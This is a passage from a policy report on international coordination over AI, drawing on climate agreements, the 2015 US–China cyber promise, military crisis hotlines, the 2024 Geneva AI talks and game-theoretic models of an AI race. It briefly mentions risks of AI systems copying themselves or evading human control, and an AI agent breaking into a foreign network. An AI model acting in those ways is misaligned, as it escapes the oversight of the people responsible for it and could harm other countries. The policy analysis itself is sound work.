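The poor results since 2025 fit this reading but do not prove it. Sue Biniaz, a US lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that the United States had often acted as a broker between other countries, and that its absence might make agreement harder. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, replied in effect that Trump's officials would have done more harm by taking part in the talks than by staying away. Both can be right, since a hostile delegation would not have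 brokered anything. China has defended the UN process without obviously taking over as broker. It hosted a ministerial meeting in Brussels with the EU and Canada in June 2026, where its environment minister said that the absence of some countries would not slow cooperation, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest.

### Regime complexes and climate clubs

Two proposals from before the Paris Agreement do not rely on a leading country. The first, *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) by Robert Keohane and David Victor, argued that governments' interests differ too much, and governments know too little about what others will do, for them to build one comprehensive treaty. Keohane and Victor instead expected a *regime complex*, a loose set of institutions with no authority over them all, including the UN climate convention, the ozone treaty, the G20, development banks and deals between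 two countries. Governments can make progress in one of these when they are stuck in another, and can drop what does not work. But the rules may conflict, or each government may pick the forum with the weakest requirements.

Antalya offers some support. The declaration failed, but about 80 countries backed a voluntary goal to raise electricity to 35 percent of the world's final energy use by 2035, according to Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala*. However, having several forums gives little protection against a powerful state that sets out to obstruct them. In 2025 Washington threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators that supported a plan to cut shipping emissions at the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, and members postponed the plan.

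Like Barrett, the economist William Nordhaus saw free riding as the main obstacle, but he proposed a different approach in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would each adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Unlike the ozone treaty's ban on trade in CFCs, the tariff would also apply to ordinary goods.

William Nordhaus modelled a climate club whose members agree on a target carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. Each of the model's 15 regions joins only if joining leaves it better off. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions substantially was stable. With a target price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, tariffs of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff was too low to do so.

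A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the higher price is so much harder. A country cuts emissions until the last tonne costs as much as the carbon price. If the cost per tonne rises steadily from zero, the total cost is half the price times the tonnes cut. Suppose that a price of $25 leads a country to cut 50 million tonnes. The cost is

½ × $25 × 50 million = $625 million

At a carbon price of $100, the country cuts four times as much as at $25, at four times the price, so its cost is 16 times higher, or $10 billion instead of $625 million. If it also sells $100 billion of goods a year to club members and its exporters absorb half of any tariff, each 1 percent of tariff costs it $500 million. Ignoring the small benefit it gets from its own cuts, the country will join the $25 club if the tariff is above 1.25 percent, but the $100 club only if the tariff is above 20 percent.

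Trade pressure can win broad support for modest measures more easily than for demanding ones. Members of Nordhaus's climate club also gain from the tariff itself, which makes their threat to impose it believable, but his result would weaken if outsiders retaliated. The closest real scheme, the EU's carbon border charge, has applied in full since January 2026. It covers only a few products, such as steel and cement, and charges for the carbon emitted in making them, so it puts much less pressure on a country's economy than Nordhaus's tariff would. A climate club can replace a missing leader only if its members have large enough markets, and a club without the United States would have to impose its tariff on American goods.

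### What the climate record suggests for AI

When the United States left the Paris Agreement, other governments stayed, and they could do the same with an AI agreement. They could go on sharing test results and reporting accidents, which take little effort and help each participant. But countries kept cutting emissions largely because cheaper power, cleaner air and new export industries made clean energy worth the investment. Holding back a capable AI model usually brings no comparable benefit. It would be worthwhile only where the danger falls mainly on the country running the model, as when an unreliable system could damage that country's own power grid.

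An AI agreement would also depend far more on the leading developers' governments than the Paris Agreement depends on any one member. Warming depends on total emissions, so cuts by 190 countries still help if the United States makes none. But if every developer except one withheld models that could help design a pathogen, the remaining developer could undo most of the benefit by releasing its own.

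Delaying climate policy does serious harm, but later governments can still act. UNEP estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. By contrast, no later government could undo a leak of dangerous AI weights.

National pledges could still be useful for AI, particularly on measures governments already want to take, such as testing AI systems before release. The Paris Agreement suggests that such pledges attract many members and that an American president can make one without the Senate. The next president can withdraw it just as easily. According to Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute, doubts about American commitment on climate are likely to last for the foreseeable future, and other governments would have the same doubts about an American promise on AI.

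In 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States because of a dispute over Taiwan, even though climate change threatens both countries. This shows the risk of relying on bilateral talks. The UN climate talks continued, but no comparable body could handle an AI accident between the two countries. A crisis over Taiwan is also one of the times when they would most need to explain such an accident to each other.

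## US–China agreements on cyber theft and crisis communication, 1998–2026

In August 2022, in response to a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington and broke off military contacts meant to keep an accident from becoming a war. An AI incident channel would depend on the same two governments. China appeared to keep a 2015 promise on commercial hacking for about two years, and the crisis lines between the two countries have often failed when one side wanted to talk.

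### The promise of September 2015

American officials distinguish between two kinds of computer espionage. They accept that every intelligence service steals government secrets, their own included, but they object when a state steals a company's designs to help that company's competitors. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, traced years of such theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The two governments set up a working group on cyber issues that summer. In May 2014 the United States indicted five officers from the unit, and China suspended the group, according to the EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*

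In April 2015, President Obama issued an order that let the government freeze the property of foreign hackers. By late August, newspapers were reporting that his officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, he called the cyber theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Xi Jinping was due in Washington the following week and had already sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

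On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of ..." to give companies a competitive advantage. The text published by the White House that day covered trade secrets but not ordinary espionage. It would not have prohibited the theft of US government personnel records on about 22 million people, a breach that American officials had blamed on China that summer.

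Under the agreement, ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with investigations. A hotline would handle disputes over those requests, but there would be no inspectors. Spetalnick and Martina (2015) reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place. In November, within two months of the agreement, the G20 leaders adopted much the same promise, which made it a wider norm.

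The meetings began on schedule, with one in December 2015 and two in 2016. By June 2016 officials had settled the hotline's procedures and planned to test it before September, according to The Diplomat's *China US talks on cybercrime* (2016).

### FireEye's count of intrusions

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) was the first detailed study of whether Chinese hacking had changed. FireEye followed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, from early 2013 to mid-2016. It counted a compromise whenever a group remotely entered a victim's network. The data came from its breach investigations, its monitoring service and the security products it had sold.

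FireEye found 262 compromises, 182 of them on American networks and the rest in 25 other countries. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly figures are for active compromises, so a long intrusion probably appears in several months.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Another drop came shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. Even after the agreement, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

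FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks, and its coverage varied by region. The count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. The decline was large enough that it was probably real, but the data cannot show how much theft continued undetected.

FireEye's findings also don't show whether China kept its promise. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group collected files on navigation software inside an American technology company, apparently to steal them. Such software has both military and commercial uses. The agreement prohibited such theft only if it was meant to help companies, and FireEye could not see what happened to stolen data.

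### Why the hacking fell and then returned

One explanation is Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which brought scattered hacking units under central control. His anti-corruption campaign also discouraged officers from using state equipment for private gain. These changes would have led to fewer and more carefully chosen intrusions even without American pressure.

The other main explanation for the decline is US pressure. The decline started within weeks of the indictments. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, cited the indictments and the embarrassment caused by Mandiant's 2013 report, according to NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US*. The steep drop in the summer of 2015 also coincided with the threat of sanctions. Because the reforms and the pressure overlapped, FireEye's figures cannot show how much each contributed.

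The agreement cannot have caused the initial decline. Sanger (2016) reported in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that American intelligence officials largely shared this view. The agreement may still have prolonged the decline by giving Xi a public promise to keep and Obama a reason to hold back sanctions.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement. The US Trade Representative reported the same month that the theft was continuing. In December the United States indicted two men it accused of working with China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the men's group had broken into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, and American officials called this a violation of the agreement. China denied the charge.

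Prosecutors said that campaign began in about 2014, so some of the theft may never have stopped. The case also suggests that the work had moved from the army to the security ministry, which is more consistent with the reorganisation than with a decision to give up commercial spying.

By 2018 Washington was also imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over the theft of technology. A penalty deters cheating only if a state can avoid it by complying, and Beijing now had less reason to think that compliance would prevent penalties. The Trump administration had also replaced the ministers' meetings with a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then stopped.

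After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, the Trump administration curbed investigations into hackers linked to Beijing, according to Mint's *Trump once talked tough with China. Now he's playing nice*. This may have helped preserve the trade truce, but it also makes it harder for Washington to tell whether China is keeping its promises on hacking.

### The crisis lines in use

In January 1998 the US and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which naval and air officers meet to discuss safety. The agreement was not designed for use during an emergency. The two presidents got a direct telephone link the same year, but after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin took about a week to accept a call from President Clinton.

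On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on Hainan island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who could tell them about the crew. China held the 24 Americans for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing. American and Chinese officers did not hold a special meeting under the maritime agreement until September.

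The defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in February 2008 and first used it that April. In 2014 they added rules for encounters between their ships, and in 2015 rules for aircraft and for communication in a crisis. None of these arrangements required either side to answer a call. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in empty rooms.

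The clearest success came in October 2020, when US intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Officials from both armed forces had just held their first working-group meeting on crisis communications, according to a Pentagon statement carried by Defense-Aerospace. On 30 October General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, whom he already knew, to assure him that no attack was coming.

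On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon blown off course. The same day, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused and later said that the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. In June China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, declined to meet Austin while American sanctions on Li remained in place.

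Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. But in November 2024 China again refused to meet Austin, this time over American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Why Beijing has distrusted crisis lines

American ships and aircraft operate near China far more often than Chinese ones operate near the United States. Many Chinese officials have therefore seen crisis lines as a licence for risky American behaviour. In their view, Washington has less reason to keep its surveillance planes away if it can count on a telephone call to contain an accident, while uncertainty about China's reaction might make American commanders more careful. Li Shangfu argued in 2023 that the way to prevent accidents was for foreign ships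 and aircraft to stay away from the area around China.

The argument depends on how much the crisis line would change American conduct. Suppose 1,000 close encounters a year lead to two accidents, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming a military clash. The expected number of clashes is 0.2 a year. If a crisis line cuts the chance of escalation to 5 percent, the expected number falls to 0.1. It would return to 0.2 only if the line led the United States to double the number of encounters.

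The US government replies that international law allows these operations and that they will continue with or without a hotline. American warships did keep sailing through the Taiwan Strait during the suspension of 2022–2023. American officials also blame Chinese pilots for the danger. In the Atlantic Council's *Analyzing the Pentagon's 2023 China Military Power Report*, a Pentagon official counts more than 280 coercive and risky intercepts of American and allied aircraft in about two years.

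Beijing objects to the operations themselves as well as to the accidents they might cause, so the calculation does not settle the dispute. Even after the maritime talks of November 2025, the Chinese navy's statement criticised American patrols, Reuters reported in *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*.

Distrust may be only one reason that calls go unanswered. In an emergency, Chinese officers may also have to wait for the Communist Party's leaders to agree on a position before they can say anything useful. That delay would remain even if Chinese officials viewed hotlines more favourably.

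### The talks of November 2026

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry called this the working group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. If the first was in October 2020, the group has met four times in six years.

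Naval and air officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They reviewed how both sides had followed the encounter rules over the year and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Contacts between senior commanders had resumed that autumn after a two-year gap.

The memorandum was still unfinished in early December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). This time the delay seems to come from Washington. World Journal's *美中磋商軍事備忘錄* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Beijing wants to complete the memorandum, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree over its scope. One question is whether it should cover crises over Taiwan or nuclear weapons, which analysts consider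 too serious for the existing working groups. Interfax's *КНР и США разрабатывают соглашение для предотвращения инцидентов между военными* (2026) cites a source in the same investigation who said the two countries still had no permanent system for their top leaders to manage crises.

### When officials pick up the phone

A crisis line needs named people at each end who have the authority to answer. Milley could give his assurance directly to China's most senior staff officer. By contrast, the Chinese delegation in November 2026 included a senior colonel who was deputy head of a bureau, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. He could arrange a call but probably could not decide what to say in one. An AI accident may begin inside a private company, so the official who answers would also need the power to get information from that company quickly.

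Governments find it easier to contact each other about an incident if they have agreed on triggers, meaning events that require a call. Without them, an official who calls a rival about an accident may seem to be admitting fault, and no rule requires the call. Advance notice of missile tests avoids this problem. China gave the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. Outsiders can see a missile launch, but they could rarely prove the intent on which the 2015 promise on hacking depended. A trigger for AI would work better if it named something observable, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, regardless of what its developer had intended.

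Regular use keeps a crisis channel working between emergencies. Operators on the US–Soviet hotline exchanged test messages every hour. The maritime talks serve a similar purpose, though much less frequently, by bringing together officers who may later have to explain an accident to each other. Under the 2015 cyber agreement, officials were to exchange ordinary requests for help and use the hotline only when a request caused a dispute. This was a sensible design, but the ministers' meetings that supported the agreement lasted less than two years.

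The hardest condition to meet is that neither government cuts off contact as political punishment. Beijing has suspended contacts over indictments and a visit to Taiwan, and has refused meetings over sanctions and arms sales. Washington has done this too. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, restricted military exchanges after the 2001 collision. Suspending talks is an easy way to show anger, because the harm becomes visible only if an accident happens while the line is closed.

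AI may give Beijing more reason to keep a crisis line open than surveillance flights do. Military encounters at sea and in the air happen mostly near China, where Beijing can tell US forces to leave. An AI accident could start in either country, and if a Chinese system damaged American networks, Beijing would need Washington to answer its call.

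## The first US–China exchanges on AI, 2019–2024

American and Chinese experts have met regularly but unofficially since 2019 to discuss the dangers of AI. The two governments held one meeting of their own, in May 2024. American officials believed they could talk to China about safety while denying it the chips needed to build the best systems. Chinese officials mostly treated safety and the chip restrictions as a single subject.

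### Unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between unofficial experts Track 2. The longest-running Track 2 dialogue on AI began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two private foundations paid for it, and the teams met in neutral countries. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, by April 2024 they had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should be used in line with the laws of war and under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must make any final decision to use nuclear weapons.

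The teams also found that they needed a glossary. In February 2024 they worked through six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than looking for a shared one. The work was modest but useful, because a promise about "autonomous" weapons means little if two armies use the word for different machines.

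Scientists had a separate forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023. At a session in Beijing in March 2024, American, Chinese and other researchers named five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. The red lines included self-replication without human control and helping to develop weapons, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay.

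Experts can agree more easily than officials because they commit only themselves. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, cite a count of eight unofficial or semi-official US–China dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024, only two of which focused on the safety of frontier systems. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military, and few came from the companies that build AI. Including more engineers also has risks. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or reveal what their own country's systems can do.

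China Focus also points out that the American participants had little influence on the people who wrote policy in Washington. Chinese participants tended to work closer to the state, which gave them better access to officials but made it harder for Americans to tell an independent opinion from a government position.

### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China, and restricted sales of the equipment for making such chips. Officials justified the controls by saying that China could use the chips in supercomputers that model weapons, and that its policy of combining civilian and military research made it unsafe to supply even civilian buyers.

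Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim three weeks earlier. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Beijing therefore had some reason to doubt that the controls were only about weapons. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance.

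The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, traces them to two ideas. The first, compute governance, came from researchers worried about AI safety, who reasoned that because advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips, a government that controls the chips can control who builds it. The second was that the United States should exploit "choke points", technologies that a rival cannot easily replace. According to the essay, concern about anyone misusing AI became concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022.

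Some early supporters of the controls valued them for safety, but in Chinese eyes they became evidence that American talk of safety was a cover for containment. China signed a declaration on AI safety a year after the controls began, so the essay goes too far in claiming that they have blocked any international system for AI safety. Its objection that China's leading AI developers are civilian firms with few or no military links does not answer the American concern, because an army can use a chip or a model that a civilian firm bought or built.

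### From Xi's initiative to Bletchley Park

The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China on 17 October 2023. The next day Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's views on how the world should govern AI. It supports a larger voice for developing countries, respect for each country's own policies, and discussions about a new international institution under the United Nations. It also opposes using "technological monopolies" and unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply of AI technology, a clear reference to the chip controls. The Australian Institute of International Affairs sees the initiative as an attempt to present China as a champion of the developing world.

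Two weeks later Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm if people deliberately misused it or lost control of it, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The declaration set no limits on AI and created no enforcement body.

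China's signature was still informative. Some Western politicians had opposed inviting China, and it signed on to a concern that many people then considered speculative. That same month, however, China declined to join an American-led declaration on the military use of AI, which 55 countries eventually endorsed. Camp and Bachman suggest that Beijing may not have wanted to limit its military options.

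On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that unless the two sides settled on common objectives, they might create "another forum for ritual airing of grievances".

### Seven hours in Geneva

The delegations met at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. They talked for seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese.

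Before the talks, American officials said that their technology controls were "not up for negotiation". One of them also argued for talking on the grounds that other countries would be more likely to accept the American approach to AI safety if they saw the United States dealing seriously with China (South China Morning Post, 2024).

The Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Center said in a radio interview that the Chinese had been courteous but had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI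 could inform this week's summit*, 2026).

In their public summaries of the first AI dialogue, the Americans complained of China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese complained of American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. China also wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI, a role the American summary did not mention.

Several analysts blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who hoped to get the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe a similar mismatch. But according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks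 on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation also included the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator, which between them make much of China's AI policy. These bodies may have sent generalists, or they may have sent people who could discuss the risks but had been instructed to discuss something else.

Nearly all the detailed accounts of the meeting come from Americans, who had an interest in blaming the other side. Sullivan's verdict was milder than Center's. In *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, published in Mint, he concedes that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

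The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks. Sullivan discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in August 2024, and the Biden administration spent its last months seeking a narrower statement on nuclear weapons. The American election was less than six months after Geneva, so Beijing had reason to wait and see who would be president. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they preferred a more laissez-faire policy and did not seem particularly interested. Neither government had much reason to hurry back after Geneva, where the Chinese wanted to talk about little except chips, which the Americans would not negotiate over. In September 2026, Xiao (2026) called the gap of more than two years "remarkable" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

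### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two countries found it easier to support each other at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had proposed and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries acquire and use AI. The United States supported it, and China's ambassador publicly thanked the United States for its "positive role". Both resolutions passed without a vote.

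The American resolution dealt mainly with how developers and governments should make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", including by testing it and respecting human rights. China's dealt mainly with improving access to AI through training, infrastructure and technical help. Each sponsor also borrowed from the other's priorities, with the Americans putting "sustainable development" in their title and the Chinese repeating the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

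Both resolutions were non-binding and excluded military AI. The United States could support the Chinese text's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" while still refusing to sell China chips, and China could endorse American language on human rights without changing how its police used facial recognition. By backing each other's texts, the two governments showed they were willing to let each other take some credit. This has some diplomatic value, but it is weak evidence that they agreed about what AI developers should do.

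### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" at a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise about their own weapons in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

Sullivan writes in Mint that this one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. China distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would mean departing from Russia's position. Relations on nuclear matters were also poor, and in July 2024 China had suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

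MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither government's restraint depended on the other's. Each already thought it unwise to let a machine start a nuclear war, and the two negotiated only when and where to say so. If that is right, the statement is closer to what Keohane called harmony than to cooperation, because neither side had to change its policy. China did make a small diplomatic sacrifice by taking a position that Russia had resisted. It also made a public commitment that others could invoke against it, though they could not verify its compliance.

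The statement was narrower than many descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times reported that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but that term also covers the radars and satellites that detect an attack, the computers that interpret their signals and the networks that carry orders. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their wording would allow an AI system to report incoming missiles, estimate their number and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to act might approve the recommendation with no independent way of checking it, and this would still be consistent with the statement because a human had made the decision.

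The two leaders did not define "human control" or specify how much time and information a person needs to exercise it. They also did not address cyberattacks by one side's AI system on the other's warning network, which could cause a false alarm even if humans made every launch decision.

### Comparing the documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in documents written mainly for each country's own public. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers. They read them in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

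They rated the overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. The main results were:

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
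| **Moderate** | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing, including simulated attacks; outside audits; registration or licensing; watermarks |
| **Weak** | Loss of privacy | Controls on data and computing power; legal liability; disclosure; formal risk assessments; pilot schemes |

Agreement was strongest on ordinary product safety and only moderate on dangerous capabilities, the category that includes most of the risks the Americans wanted to discuss in Geneva. Both sides mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but they often meant different things. In Biden's 2023 executive order, the concern was how much an AI system would add to a person's ability to build such a weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models produced text about hazardous chemicals, and classified such text under "content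 security" along with gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee referred to AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but dropped the reference from a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more in the American ones.

The ratings are judgements, and the researchers did not calculate how often two readers gave the same passage the same label. The sample is also lopsided. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Almost half of the Chinese passages came from companies, whose papers may not reflect the Chinese government's views. A concern shared in documents does not show that either government enforces its rules, or that talks on the subject would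 achieve anything.

### Agreement on words, and a little more

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, tested that last point in a small poll before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026. He asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in Track 2 talks or AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for government talks, some of them taken from the document comparison. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful on almost every topic. The poll is weak evidence because it covered only 13 people, drawn largely from Kimmel's contacts, and years of failed talks may have made the negotiators too gloomy. Still, their scepticism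 fits the record up to 2024, when the experts' list of red lines had no official counterpart and the one substantive statement concerned nuclear weapons.

In this period the two governments mostly agreed on wording, and nothing they signed required either to give up a system, a sale or a military programme. The nuclear statement went a little further because it was specific and because China accepted it despite Russia's opposition. It suggests that the two governments could agree where each already wanted to restrain itself, which is a real but narrow basis for coordination.

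Timing may also have contributed a good deal to the failure in Geneva. In early 2024 Chinese models were weaker and fewer Chinese researchers studied extreme risks. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, has since developed its own tests for such risks, with results that a co-founder of Anthropic called similar to his company's. Even Center, who strongly criticizes what happened in Geneva, thinks Chinese researchers now take the dangers more seriously.

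The United States was partly right to believe that safety could be kept separate from the contest over technology. On 2 December 2024, 16 days after the Lima statement, Washington imposed another round of chip controls, and Beijing responded by banning exports of several minerals to the United States. Neither government withdrew its promise on nuclear weapons, but that promise had nothing to do with chips. The two governments could not discuss a cap on the computing power used to train AI separately from the technology contest, because China would be negotiating over a resource that the United States was trying to deny it.

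## Models of an AI race and designs for a verifiable agreement, 2016–2026

By the end of 2024 the United States and China had promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, but they had not begun to negotiate limits on how far either could develop AI. Researchers outside government had been studying that problem for more than a decade. Some modelled why developers race and what might stop them, and others drafted agreements that rivals could verify. Most of this work concerns *superintelligence*, AI that would far exceed people at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, and experts disagree about whether and when anyone will. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the two countries will intensify as developers approach even human-level AI.

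### Why careful developers might cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) contains the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

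A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability varies at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Capability usually decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small the teams differ little and cutting safety can easily decide it.

Suppose that *n* teams compete and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *xse*/µ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and it has now made those victories riskier, which costs it *x*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

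*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which means *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When µ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With µ equal to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

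| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that rivals share discoveries or merge their projects. More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the level of hostility, so a close race pushes even the leader to take risks.

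The AI industry today resembles the public case, because everyone can see roughly where their rivals stand from test scores. Inspections might make a race more dangerous if they revealed how close a rival was without limiting what it could do next. Secrecy, however, makes an agreement harder to reach.

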